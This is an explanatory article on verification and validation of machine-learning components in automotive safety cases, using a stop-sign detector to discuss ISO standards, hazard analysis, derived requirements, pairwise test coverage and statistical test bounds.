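# Verification and validation in safety arguments for machine-learning components

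## What verification and validation mean for a learned component

Verification and validation (V&V) are the two kinds of checking that engineers do before they call a safety-critical system fit for use. People often use the terms interchangeably, and those who distinguish them do so in different ways. This rarely does much harm for ordinary software, but it does more for a learned component. Such a component is part of a larger system, and engineers fit its behaviour to data instead of programming it rule by rule. Nobody can tell what it will do in an untried case by reading it line by line, so it matters which checks address the weaknesses the developers have listed and which, if any, address the rest.

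### A stop-sign detector

A car might use a neural network to mark stop signs in pictures from a camera behind its windscreen. Engineers trained the network on many labelled photographs, and none of its code describes an octagon or the colour red. It works most of the time, but it repeatedly misses signs in fog. This is a failure mode, a recurring way in which the component gives a wrong output. The fog is the triggering condition, the circumstance in the world that sets off the failure mode. The detector may well have other failure modes, such as missing signs behind a branch or reporting a stop sign when a bus passes with a photograph of one on its side.

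How much a failure mode matters depends on where the car drives. The makers specify an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions, such as roads, weather and speeds, in which the system is meant to work. If the domain is town streets in a region without snow, a detector that fails on snow-covered signs may still be good enough, provided the car can detect snow if it falls.

Verification and validation provide evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. This argument matters more for a learned component than for most car parts because there are fewer detailed requirements to follow. The main guidance for cars comes from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Its *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) says in the introduction that applications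 vary too much, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements on process or product. It focuses instead on the principles of an argument that each project has to build for itself. BSI, the British standards body, has worked through an example safety case under ISO/PAS 8800 for a learned component that identifies traffic signs within its operational design domain.

The safety case for the stop-sign detector must establish whether the detector works despite the weaknesses its developers can foresee, and how likely it is to fail in ways they have not foreseen. In one line of safety engineering, verification covers the foreseeable weaknesses and validation covers the unforeseen ones, but this is not what the two words originally meant.

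### Boehm's pair

The classical definitions come from software engineering. In *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984), Barry Boehm summarized verification as the developer's question "Am I building the product right?" and validation as "Am I building the right product?"

Suppose the detector is required to find a stop sign from 40 metres away in daylight. To verify this, the developers photograph signs from 40 metres and count the misses. To validate it, they have to ask whether the requirement itself is adequate. A car at 70 km/h that needs one second to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² travels about 46 metres before stopping, so it can pass the sign even if the detector meets its requirement.

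Boehm's pair makes no reference to what anybody knows or has foreseen. Verification measures the product against the specification, and validation measures it against the need that the specification was supposed to capture. (Machine-learning engineers also speak of a "validation set", which is data held back during training to tune a model's settings. That is a third sense of the word and has nothing to do with the other two.)

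### Sorting scenarios by what the developers know

ISO introduced a division by knowledge in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO/PAS 21448, 2019), a publicly available specification. It covers hazards that arise when nothing in the car has broken, such as when a sensor or algorithm works as built but misreads the road. ISO's examples include functions that use machine learning. ISO defines "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk from such shortcomings and from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Failed chips and programming errors fall under an older series, ISO 26262.

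The things ISO sorts are scenarios. A scenario is a stretch of traffic with some duration, a sequence of scenes connected by actions and events. Developers either know a given scenario or do not, and it is either safe or unsafe, which gives four areas. Here they are with the stop-sign detector filled in:

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 1: a clean sign in daylight | Area 2: a sign in fog, which the developers know the detector misses |
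| **Unknown** | Area 4: a strange light that nobody has tried and that does no harm | Area 3: a sign that the detector misses for a reason nobody has thought of |

ISO offers the areas as a mental model and suggests imagining the size of each as its proportion of all scenarios. Area 4 is included for completeness and is not used further. When a tester finds an unsafe scenario in Area 3, it moves into Area 2 because it is now known. Developers can then move it into Area 1 by improving the function or restricting its use (the detector could, for instance, hand over to the driver in fog). The goal for Area 2 is an acceptably small size. The goal for Area 3 is less strict, which is to make it as small as possible with an acceptable level of effort.

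Definition 3.18 of the 2019 specification describes validation as a set of activities for gaining confidence that an item can accomplish its expected functions and missions, which is close to Boehm's definition. A note under the definition instead distinguishes verification from validation by area, with verification addressing "mainly" Area 2 and validation "mainly" Area 3, including unknown use cases. The list of terms has no entry for verification, so this note is the nearest thing to a definition of it.

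The clause titles follow the note. Clause 10, "Verification of the SOTIF (Area 2)", requires developers to show that sensors, algorithms and actuators behave as expected in known hazardous scenarios and under foreseeable misuse, and that the tests cover the system sufficiently. Clause 11, "Validation of the SOTIF (Area 3)", requires them to show that the same parts do not cause an unreasonable level of risk in real-life use.

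ISO lists requirement-based tests only under verification, and long-term vehicle tests and fleet tests only under validation. It lists noise injection and randomized inputs, such as flipped images or ghost targets on a radar, under both. A thousand noisy pictures of stop signs can therefore serve either purpose. Developers are verifying when they check that the detector tolerates a noise level set by a requirement, and validating when they use the noise to look for failures they had not imagined. For validation tests, ISO also expects a rationale that the mix of inputs is representative of the environment, or of the particular use case, that the test stands for.

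### Braking for a beverage can

An annex to the 2019 specification works through the example of automatic emergency braking. A radar measures the distance to whatever is in front of the car, and the system brakes when a collision looks imminent. The hazard is that the car may brake for no reason on a busy road and be hit from behind. The example does not depend on machine learning, but the difficulty is much the same as for the stop-sign detector, because the system has to determine what a sensor signal represents.

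The developers first look for circumstances that could fool the radar. Manhole covers, tunnels and beverage cans all return an echo that the system could mistake for an obstacle. This is unacceptable, so the developers limit how long or how hard the system may brake on its own. They then verify the system by testing the known scenarios on a test track, in simulation or during an endurance run, and repeat this in each new project. In ISO's example, the only known scenario that remains a problem is a moving beverage can, which the system still detects and reacts to. The developers accept this because they assume a can will very rarely move about in front of the car.

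The developers then validate the vehicle by testing it on cases derived from technical analysis and from "error guessing", an experienced tester's hunch about where something will break. Next, they send it on an endurance run representative of the market where it will be sold, to get statistical evidence about any remaining unknown scenarios. The run can be shorter if the developers can justify reusing experience from earlier projects.

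The can is a known unsafe scenario, and verification has served its purpose by confirming that the system gets it wrong. How often the scenario occurs is still an open question, because the example assumes that it is rare instead of measuring its frequency. That assumption is probably fine for cans, but it would be harder to accept for a stop-sign detector whose developers assumed, by similar reasoning, that few signs will have a branch in front of them.

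### The 2022 edition and the neighbouring definitions

ISO replaced the 2019 specification with a full international standard, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022). The specification was mainly for driver assistance at automation levels 1 and 2, where a human still watches the road, while the standard extends to level 5, full automation.

The new edition also changed the titles of the two clauses. ISO (2022) calls clause 10 "Evaluation of known scenarios" and clause 11 "Evaluation of unknown scenarios". The standard is still organised mainly by whether scenarios are known, but it no longer relies on the words "verification" and "validation" to mark that division. Both words still appear within the clauses. Clause 10 has subclauses on verification for sensing, planning algorithms, actuation and the integrated system, and clause 11 includes "validation results" among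 its outputs. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), a paper on validation mileage, accordingly describes the evaluation of known scenarios as work "with a focus on verification activities", which makes verification the emphasis of that work and no longer its definition. Clause 10 also gained a subclause on the residual risk from known hazardous scenarios. In the 2019 text, the only subclause on residual risk was in the validation clause, which covered unknown scenarios.

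The 2022 list of terms has no entry for "verification" or "validation" and refers readers to the vocabulary of ISO 26262. However, its note on "validation target" describes validation as the assurance, from examination and tests, that the system will achieve the acceptance criteria for the identified hazards with a sufficient level of confidence. An acceptance criterion marks the level of risk that is still reasonable, for example one accident in a given number of kilometres. The note moves back towards Boehm's sense of validation because it ties validation to a risk threshold that counts all failures, whether their causes are familiar or unexpected.

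In *A Survey on Methods for the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning Based Systems* (2020), Gesina Schwalbe and Martin Schels took an intermediate position, treating validation as the activity that finds missing requirements and test cases. This narrows Boehm's doubt about the specification to what the specification leaves out. It also comes close to ISO's division by knowledge, since a requirement missing by oversight is one nobody had thought of.

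ISO/PAS 8800, the 2024 document on artificial intelligence, keeps the classical sense of verification. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reproduces its definition as confirmation, through objective evidence, "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". According to the paper, validation should then ensure that the AI system still meets the safety requirements allocated to it once engineers have built it into the larger system. On this reading, engineers verify a detector on the bench and validate it in the car. The order of headings in ISO's clause on the subject is at least compatible with this reading, since it goes from testing the component, through integration and verification, to safety validation.

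A definition based on specified requirements is only as useful as those requirements. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) raises this objection to ISO/PAS 8800. According to the paper, ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken down the acceptable risk of the whole vehicle into testable targets, such as error rates, and assigned them to the AI component. The paper argues that this can't be taken for granted for level 3 systems, in which the car drives and a person stands by to take over.

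The vocabulary may well change again. ISO lists the 2022 standard as due for revision and put ISO/PAS 8800 at the same stage in February 2026. A successor series, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*, is in preparation, and its first part is to define the terms.

From here on, verification means checking a component against written requirements, which express the known failure modes. Validation means finding out what the requirements missed and whether the remaining risk is acceptable in real use.

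### Why the two divisions nearly coincide

That pair of senses mixes Boehm's division with ISO's, which is acceptable here because the two mostly agree for learned components. They agree because a learned component has so thin a specification. Engineers can write down what a conventional brake controller must do for each combination of inputs and then check the code against that text, but nobody can write down what a stop sign looks like in every light, at every angle and behind every kind of dirt. If somebody could, there would be little need to train a network. The training photographs are used in place of a written specification.

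When such a detector fails in a way that surprises its developers, therefore, usually no written requirement covers the case. ISO's 2022 edition calls this an "insufficiency of specification" and gives the example of a system that cannot handle an uncommon road sign because the sign is not part of its specification. Finding an unknown gap of this sort is validation under either division, because developers have not yet identified the gap and it puts the specification itself in doubt. Once developers know of a failure mode, they can write a requirement for it, such as that the detector must find the sign through haze of a given density. Boehm and the 2019 drafters would both call checking that requirement verification.

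The same edition has a companion term, "performance insufficiency", for a limit of technical capability such as a sensor's short range. ISO notes that insufficiencies of either type can be known or unknown. This allows mixed cases, in which the two divisions do not match.

An unknown failure can violate an existing requirement. Suppose the developers have specified that the detector must find a sign at every brightness between two limits. It passes tests at five levels but misses the sign somewhere between the third and fourth. For Boehm, this is clearly a matter of verification, because the product violates that requirement. Under the 2019 scheme, the scenario belongs to Area 3, and so mainly to validation, until someone discovers it.

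The two divisions nearly coincide only if "requirement" means something precise enough to test. If developers wrote the single requirement "find every stop sign in the operational design domain", every failure would breach it, no requirement would be missing, and all validation would formally become verification. But that requirement doesn't tell a tester which cases to try, and no finite set of tests can establish that it is met. Testers would still have to look for the cases where the component fails, which is the work people call validation.

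In the opposite mixed case, the scenario is known but the requirement is wrong. An example is the detector that finds signs from 40 metres in a car that needs 46. For Boehm this is the standard example of a validation failure, but a scheme that classifies scenarios only by whether they are known puts it under verification. ISO's own annex has a similar case. A lane-keeping system steers gently when the car drifts, and drivers may come to rely on it and let go of the wheel. The designers add a warning, and studies with test persons, perhaps in a driving simulator, provide evidence that people can keep control. ISO classifies those studies as verification because hands-off driving is a known scenario. But the studies examine whether the system suits its users, which Boehm would have called validation.

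### Unknown to whom, and when

Whether a failure mode is unknown depends on whose knowledge is meant and when. ISO's 2022 edition accounts for the timing by defining insufficiencies as known or unknown "at a given point in the system lifecycle". A failure that a test driver finds in March can become a written requirement in April, and the next version of the detector will be verified against it. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) reports that ISO/PAS 8800 recommends deriving safety requirements from, among other inputs, functional insufficiencies discovered in operation after release.

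It is harder to say whose list counts. A camera manufacturer may have known for years that its lens flares when the sun is low, while the carmaker that buys the camera does not. In 2019 ISO described the discovery of limitations as joint work between the carmaker and its tiers of suppliers, and allowed for knowledge from similar projects and from the field. In the strict sense, a failure mode is unknown only if it exists and is on nobody's list at the time of the assessment. The lens flare is therefore known but missing from the carmaker's list, and the carmaker could learn of it by asking the supplier, which costs much less than running a fleet of test cars. A safety case is easier to judge if it states whose lists the developers consulted.

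The list can also be too coarse. It may include "misses signs in fog" but not "misses signs in thin fog with a low sun behind the car". ISO notes that a single use case can contain both known and unknown scenarios, and that developers can find new scenarios by combining ones they have already observed. A developer who knows about fog and about low sun may not have thought of the two together. It is safest to treat the combination as unknown until it is on the list, since no one will have tested it before then.

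That leaves the difference between a known failure mode of unknown frequency and a failure mode that nobody has thought of. The two are easy to confuse, because in both cases the developers lack a number. Write $p$ for the chance that the system fails on a given stretch of road, and suppose that each failure belongs to one mode only. Then

$$p = p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_n + p_u,$$

where $p_1$ to $p_n$ belong to the $n$ failure modes on the list and $p_u$ is everything else. The moving beverage can has a term of its own in this sum, even though nobody has measured it. And because the developers know what they are dealing with, they can take the risk of an accident apart:

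$$P(\text{crash from a can}) = P(\text{can}) \times P(\text{braking} \mid \text{can}) \times P(\text{rear collision} \mid \text{can, braking}).$$

Developers can measure the middle factor on a test track. Traffic data can help estimate the last one, since unwanted braking leads to a rear collision only if another car is following, and ISO lets developers take this exposure into account when they set a target. The example simply assumes a value for the first factor. Someone could measure it, and although the work would be tedious, it would be clear what to count.

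$p_u$ cannot be decomposed in this way, because there is nothing to condition on. The developers can only expose the system to conditions like those of real use and record any problems that were not on the list. ISO makes the same distinction in its advice on targets. A suitable target for analysing a list of known triggering events is to cover every one, whereas the target for a search for unknown events has to be a level of statistical confidence that they do not impose an unreasonable risk.

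Measuring how often a known failure mode occurs is not enough to decide whether it is acceptable. ISO also requires that no scenario be systematically unacceptable for a specific vehicle, and gives the example of a structure that makes the emergency brake overreact every time. The event is very rare when averaged over a whole fleet, but it happens every morning to a driver who passes that structure on the way to work. Similarly, a stop-sign detector could repeatedly miss a half-hidden sign at the end of a driver's street.

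## Listing foreseeable weaknesses and writing requirements for them

Developers can verify a detector only against weaknesses that somebody has written down. To list these, they can start with an accident and ask what the detector would have to do to cause it, or start with the detector and ask how it fails and whether that matters on the road. Both methods produce entries in plain words, such as "misses signs in fog". Engineers then have to turn each entry into a requirement that a tester can check, and a lot can be lost in that step.

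### Starting from the accident

A common method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the safety engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. It treats an accident as a failure of control, whether or not any part broke. *RL-STPA* (2026), a paper that adapts the method to controllers trained by trial and error, sets it out in five steps. For the stop-sign detector they would go roughly like this:

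1. Name the loss to prevent and the hazard behind it. The loss is a collision at a junction, and the hazard is a car that enters the junction without stopping.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows what each part commands and what feedback it receives.
3. Look for unsafe control actions. The car might fail to brake at a sign, brake too late, or brake where there is no sign.
4. Work out how each of these could come about. Perhaps the detector missed the sign, or found it and placed it on the wrong road.
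5. Write constraints that would prevent this.

The analysts consider the detector's mistakes only in the fourth step, after they have decided what would be dangerous. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defends this order by arguing that some properties of a complex system emerge only when its components interact, so analysts who study the components separately will miss them.

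*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* describes a car that lets its driver take both hands off the wheel on certain motorways. A learned perception function judges whether the road qualifies. If it wrongly approves a road, the driver lets go where the car still needs steering. Because the driver remains responsible, the conventional analysis under ISO 26262 put the safety goal in the class QM ("quality management"), which carries no special safety requirements. A parallel SOTIF analysis found that the same event could cause severe injuries. The engineers traced it to a possible learning problem and required the car to confirm its location by diverse kinds of sensing, which the QM classification alone would not have led them to do.

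*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts, so teams may be tempted to skip it for a component that already has a harmless-sounding label.

### Starting from the detector

The traditional way to work outwards from a component is failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA). Engineers list the ways in which each part can fail and follow the effects upwards. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020), in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*, proposed a companion to it for learned components. They classify a hazardous output by two questions: did the developers' validation lead them to expect this behaviour, and was the output accurate? Their own examples fill the four boxes:

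| | Accurate | With error |
|---|---|---|
| **Expected** | A lane-keeping system correctly locates lane markings that no longer apply | Uncorrected sensor errors make the lane edge seem farther away than it is |
| **Unexpected** | A drone banks left to avoid a collision, as its training rewards, where the rules of the air require both aircraft to bank right | A detector misses a pedestrian in dark clothes against a dark background |

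An ordinary FMEA is likely to miss the "accurate" column, because nothing has failed in those cases. For example, the stop-sign detector could correctly report a sign that is lying on the back of a roadworks lorry. The "unexpected" row is a reminder that the list will be incomplete. Smith and colleagues expect developers to handle that row more by catching bad outputs at runtime than by preventing them.

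Developers can consult published catalogues for ideas about what can go wrong inside the network. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) lists nine "safety concerns" from its authors' work at Bosch. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) expands these to fourteen and sorts them by origin: the open world, the data, the network itself, and the way developers evaluate it. The entries include brittleness (a small change to the input can cause a large change in the output), poor labels, changes in the world after training, and test pictures nearly identical to training pictures.

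The catalogues list causes, which still have to be turned into failure modes. For example, nobody can test for "brittleness" without saying which changes the detector should tolerate. Abrecht and colleagues have good reason to organise the entries by cause, because one wrong output can have several causes with different remedies. The detector can miss a stop sign because an attacker put a sticker on it, or because the sign's design was absent from the training pictures. Training on attacked images may help with the sticker, but it will do little for the unfamiliar design.

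### From cause to collision

*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) links these elements in a causal chain. If the training data contain few foggy images, the trained network has an insufficiency that does no harm until the car meets fog, the triggering condition. The network then gives an erroneous output. Post-processing may compensate, for instance by checking the output against a second sensor. If it does not, the system takes an unsafe action and the hazard arises.

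Engineers can follow the chain in either direction. An FMEA-like analysis starts from a type of insufficiency and traces its causes and effects. A deductive analysis starts from a particular failure found in testing and works back to the cause. Engineers can also add a safety measure at each link, such as more foggy pictures before release or a plausibility check during driving.

Burton states the resulting requirement as a contract:

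$$\forall i \in I:\quad A(i) \Rightarrow G(i, M(i)).$$

Here $I$ is the set of possible inputs, $M(i)$ is the system's output for input $i$, $A$ stands for the assumptions about the environment, and $G$ for the guarantee. For the stop-sign detector, $A$ might be that a sign is within 80 metres and the fog is no thicker than a stated limit, and $G$ might be that the output contains a correctly placed stop sign. Nobody can prove that $G$ holds for every input that satisfies $A$, so Burton replaces this requirement with a probabilistic one. $G$ must hold for at least an agreed share of those inputs, weighted by how often they occur in the operational design domain.

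If the fog exceeds the limit, the contract guarantees nothing about the detector's performance, so another part of the car must detect this. $G$ need not be an average rate; Burton mentions a maximum number of successive errors as one possible constraint.

### The stop-sign case: from missed signs to a score of 0.90

Hawkins (2025) works through the whole translation in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, a worked example that BSI published in January 2025. It starts with a safety analysis of the vehicle, which sets how many stop signs the car may miss per 1,000 miles. Dividing that limit by the number of stop signs the car is expected to encounter in that distance gives the permitted chance of missing each one.

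The camera sees each sign in many frames, however, so the engineers must also decide how many detections the car needs and how early. From this Hawkins derives three safety requirements:

- **SR1:** the component detects stop signs on the planned path, in their correct location, in 95% of the frames where a sign exists within 80 metres.
- **SR2:** where there is no stop sign, the component "shall not detect a stop sign with a probability > 99% per frame".
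- **SR3:** the system places each stop sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

SR1 guards against running the sign, SR2 against needless braking, and SR3 against obeying a sign meant for another road. The 80 metres has to be enough for the car to stop from its top speed on a bad road. A car at 70 km/h that needs 46 metres to stop would have 34 metres left.

SR2 shows how hard it is to write even a short requirement. Read literally, it permits false detections in up to 99% of frames. Hawkins surely means that at least 99% of frames must have no false detections. Even then, at 30 frames a second, the detector could report a false stop sign about every three seconds, so the requirement makes sense only if a later stage ignores isolated detections.

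A machine-learning engineer can use none of the three directly, because the network outputs boxes on an image, not distances in metres. Hawkins therefore combines them into one score, mean average precision (mAP). A detector draws a box around each supposed sign and gives it a confidence score. The box counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with the true box is high enough. IoU is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Precision is the proportion of reported signs that are real, and recall is the proportion of real signs that the detector reports. Lowering the confidence threshold usually raises recall but lowers precision. Average precision summarises this trade-off across all thresholds as a number between 0 and 1, and engineers commonly take its mean over several classes of object. Recall corresponds roughly to SR1, precision to SR2 and overlap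 to SR3.

This gives two machine-learning requirements. **MLR1** sets the mAP for stop signs at no less than 0.90. **MLR2** demands the same score over six features of the environment:

| Feature | Values | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Rain | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Fog | none, low, medium, high | 4 |
| Glare angle | none, 0, 30, 60 | 4 |
| Ambient light | normal, bright, dark | 3 |
| Obscuration | none, 10%, 50% | 3 |
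| Damage to the sign | none, minor, severe | 3 |

### Requirements for the data

A network learns its behaviour from pictures, so the pictures need requirements too. Hawkins derives five from MLR1 and MLR2 and checks them against a set of about 52,000 images in 43 classes of traffic sign, which a camera recorded on German roads:

| Requirement | What the developers do about it |
|---|---|
| **DR1:** images represent what the car's own camera will see | Accept a different camera with comparable characteristics and identical resolution |
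| **DR2:** all signs are signs found on UK roads | Remove the signs that do not apply in the UK |
| **DR3:** each labelled box contains the entire sign, hidden parts included | Train the labellers and check random samples |
| **DR4:** every sign in the UK regulations of 2016 has equally many samples | Merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and discard surplus speed-limit signs |
| **DR5:** samples cover each viable combination of the six features | Add synthetic pictures where heavy rain is scarce |

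DR4 deliberately balances the signs in the data rather than matching how often they appear in real traffic, because a network that sees few examples of a rare sign may learn it badly. Hawkins notes that the verification data should not be balanced in this way.

DR5 is the ambitious one. The six features give

$$4 \times 4 \times 4 \times 3 \times 3 \times 3 = 1{,}728$$

combinations. Some may not be viable, but most are at least conceivable. If the 43 classes were equally large, each would have about 1,200 pictures, which is too few for one picture per combination even if no two pictures showed the same one. Covering every combination for every class would take over 74,000. The developers can generate some of these synthetically, but then they depend on how faithful the artificial rain is.

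### What pairwise coverage buys and loses

When there are too many combinations of values to test, a standard method in software testing is to choose a small set of tests in which every pair of values occurs together at least once. This is called pairwise coverage, and *Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) calls the set of tests a covering array.

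About twenty kinds of picture are enough to cover every pair of values, whereas covering every combination of all six features would take 1,728. There are 183 pairs, and each picture covers 15 of them. At least 16 pictures are needed, because rain and fog alone have 16 pairs and each picture covers only one of those.

The testers lose any guarantee about combinations of three features. There are 847 possible triples of values and each picture covers 20, so twenty pictures cover at most 400, fewer than half. One picture may combine thick fog with darkness, another thick fog with a half-hidden sign, and a third darkness with a half-hidden sign, while no picture has all three. Hawkins's domain experts singled out this kind of case, an obscured sign in fog and low light, and added such pictures to the verification data by hand.

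*Requirements-driven Test Generation* (2019) cites empirical studies in which combinations of two to four inputs were enough to find over 90% of software failures. But those studies concern ordinary programs, where a fault often sits on a code path that depends on a few variables. Combinatorial testing relies on few factors causing most failures, which *TestifAI* (2026) identifies as an assumption. There is some reason to doubt it for vision, because a little fog, a little glare and a small branch in front of a sign may each be harmless alone but together cause the model to miss it. The 2019 paper recommends using covering arrays together with other techniques such as random sampling.

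Testers can recover some of the loss by choosing the factors differently. *M$^3$-Test* (2026) points out, for models that answer questions about images, that the guarantee depends on how the inputs are divided into factors. If testers merge fog and ambient light into a single factor with twelve values, pairwise coverage will include every combination of fog, light and obscuration, but it will need at least 48 kinds of picture.

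Even the full set of 1,728 would rest on the assumption that one picture can represent its whole category. Wiesbrock and Großmann (2024), in *Outline of an Independent Systematic Blackbox Test for ML-based Systems*, call this the uniformity hypothesis and illustrate it with a braking system that should give the same test result at 35 km/h as at 72 km/h. The hypothesis is less plausible for "10% obscured", because a twig across one edge of the octagon and a sticker over two of the letters may hide the same area but have quite different effects.

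A pairwise set is also of little use for estimating how often the detector fails on the road. Wiesbrock and Großmann want test cases to reflect the distribution of real street scenes, but thick fog would appear in roughly a quarter of a pairwise set. The pass rate on a pairwise set measures coverage and should not go into the safety case as an estimate of risk.

### Meeting the requirement and missing the sign

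A detector can satisfy MLR1 and still be dangerous. Suppose a test set has 1,000 pictures of stop signs, 40 of which show a half-hidden sign in thick fog. If the detector misses only those 40 and raises no false alarms, its average precision is about 0.96, which is above the limit. MLR2 is meant to prevent this, but "over the features and ranges" could mean that the score must reach 0.90 for each value, for each combination of values, or on average over everything. Only a requirement for each combination would be sure to expose the problem.

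Averages can also make a detector look worse than it is. Willers and colleagues describe a car at 30 km/h that overlooks a pedestrian 500 metres away. The miss is almost certainly harmless, but a standard metric counts it the same as a miss directly in front of the car. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, warned that relying too much on a single measure tends to produce systems that pass and then behave in unintended ways. The stop-sign case, by the same lead author, relies on a single measure for performance, which is a little odd. Hawkins adds that a composite score requires an understanding of how its parts combine.

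A different problem with SR1 is that misses cluster, because causes such as fog or a branch blocking the sign persist from one frame to the next. At 70 km/h the car covers its spare 34 metres in about 1.75 seconds, or some 50 frames at 30 frames a second. If each frame had an independent 5% chance of a miss, the chance of missing the sign in all 50 would be $0.05^{50}$, which is effectively zero. In the extreme case of clustering, however, the detector finds 19 out of 20 signs in every frame and never finds the twentieth. It then meets SR1 by detecting signs in 95% of frames, but the car runs one stop sign in twenty.

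Abrecht and colleagues describe a milder version, where a detector finds an object only sporadically during a short video even though the picture hardly changes. A tracker can bridge a few missing frames, but its designers need to know how many to expect. Burton's limit on successive errors would help with this. A better SR1 might require a minimum number of detections on each approach to a sign before the car reaches its last safe braking point.

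Removing signs that don't exist in Britain from the German pictures satisfies the letter of DR2, but it doesn't add the missing British signs that DR4 requires. The stop sign is much the same in both countries, but its surroundings differ because Germans drive on the right and their signs mostly stand on that side. Mirroring the images would put the signs on the correct side but reverse the lettering. Abrecht and colleagues call such a gap a domain mismatch and warn that if it affects the test data, developers cannot accurately estimate performance in the field. A detector tested only on German roads could therefore score 0.90 in testing and do worse in Leeds.

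Finally, the table includes only the six features somebody thought of. It omits snow and dirt on the camera. More strikingly, all six describe things that make a real sign harder to recognise, and none covers things that resemble a stop sign, such as the photograph on the side of a bus, although SR2 exists because of them. Hawkins calls the list simplified, and a real project would presumably have a longer one, but that list would also be incomplete.

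### Checking the requirements themselves

A detector can meet a bad requirement, so engineers need to validate the requirements before relying on them. In the 2021 guidance, Hawkins and colleagues name expert review and simulation as two usual approaches.

In a simulation, engineers build a system that meets the proposed requirements and test it in a range of traffic scenarios. Instead of a trained network, they can use a simple program that takes the true positions of the signs and deletes 5% of the detections. The simulated car will still stop at almost every sign if the deletions are random. But if the program deletes every detection of one sign in twenty, the car will drive through those junctions without stopping, and the engineers will learn that SR1 is inadequate before they have collected any pictures. Simulation reveals this problem only if somebody thinks to try the second pattern.

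Reviewers can check whether MLR1 guarantees SR3, as it is meant to. Hawkins proposes to validate MLR1 by showing that an overlap poor enough to breach the mAP requirement also breaches the limit of 1.2 metres. As worded, this would show that MLR1 is not needlessly strict. The safety case needs the converse, that any sign placed more than 1.2 metres out would also breach MLR1.

A box that meets the IoU threshold may not locate the sign accurately enough. Suppose the car judges distance by the size of the box. At 80 metres, a box 10% too small in each direction still has an IoU of 0.81, well above the common threshold of 0.5, but it makes the sign appear about nine metres too far away. Sideways errors can cause the opposite problem. For a sign 75 centimetres wide, a shift of 30 centimetres pushes the IoU below 0.5, although SR3 would allow a shift four times as large. A reviewer could find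 both problems by hand calculation, and the remedy is probably to keep a separate requirement for position.

Experts can also miss weaknesses. Hawkins's team chose difficult combinations partly by asking what is hard for human drivers. Willers and colleagues caution that people see a scene in terms of objects and weather while a network processes pixel values, so its weaknesses need not be the ones people expect. Experts are therefore likely to be better at spotting a missing kind of weather than at predicting which wall texture the network will mistake for a stop sign.

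Requirements also change after testing begins. In Hawkins's case, the chosen network keeps its score of 0.90 only up to a moderate level of simulated haze. He suggests, as one response, renegotiating with the vehicle engineers so that the system operates only up to a certain level of fog. This makes the detector's requirement easier to meet but adds a requirement for another part of the car to measure the fog.

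## Testing the component against each known weakness

To verify that the detector finds signs in thick fog, testers can show it pictures of such signs and count the misses. The harder tasks are choosing pictures on which a weak detector would fail and working out how much a result with no misses proves.

### Setting up the test

People who did not build the detector should collect the verification pictures. Developers hold back a "test set" from training, but *Testing ML-based Systems* (Grossmann, Wiesbrock and Motta, 2021) counts it as part of building the model and calls for the testing behind a safety claim to be technically and organizationally separate. In the stop-sign case, the developers train many candidate networks and use their own test pictures to pick one. Hawkins then has people from outside the development team create the verification set.

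These testers sort their pictures by condition, which is one combination of values for the six features, such as heavy rain in the dark with a half-hidden sign. A random sample of driving would mostly show clear signs in daylight, so the testers add pictures from the ends of each feature's range and pictures of hard combinations, including some that caused problems for earlier automated vehicles. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, note that pictures chosen to demonstrate a particular point in verification may be unsuitable for training, so the verification and training collections may deliberately differ.

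The testers must set the pass criteria, including the confidence threshold the car will use, before they see any results. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) points out that mean average precision doesn't give the miss rate at that threshold. Hawkins also wants the detector to be no worse than a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog. This can serve as a criterion only once somebody has measured how many signs drivers miss in comparable fog.

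Then the testers run the test once and report the number of signs and misses for each condition. If the detector fails, the developers revise the data or the training. The testers need new pictures for the next version, at least for the conditions the detector failed, because the old pictures have now influenced the design.

### What 59 clean pictures show

Suppose the detector misses a share $p$ of the signs in one condition, and the testers draw $n$ pictures independently from that condition. The chance that it finds every sign is $(1-p)^n$, which shrinks as $p$ grows. The 95% upper bound after a clean run is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

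$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The approximation works because $\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly $-3$ and $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$ when $p$ is small. A detector with a miss rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of a run with no misses. The probability that the miss rate is below the bound need not be 95%, because it also depends on how good such detectors usually are.

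With 59 clean pictures the bound is 4.95%, and with 58 it is 5.03%. Fifty-nine is therefore the smallest number that can show a miss rate of at most 5%, the rate that SR1 allows. The table of features has 1,728 conditions, so testing each one takes

$$1{,}728 \times 59 = 101{,}952$$

pictures of stop signs alone, almost twice as many as the whole German collection has for 43 classes. To show at most one miss in 1,000, testers would need 2,995 clean pictures per condition and over five million in total. Mattioli, Delaborde and colleagues (2022), in *Empowering the trustworthiness of ML-based critical systems through engineering activities*, likewise warn that a valid demonstration could take millions of samples in the worst case.

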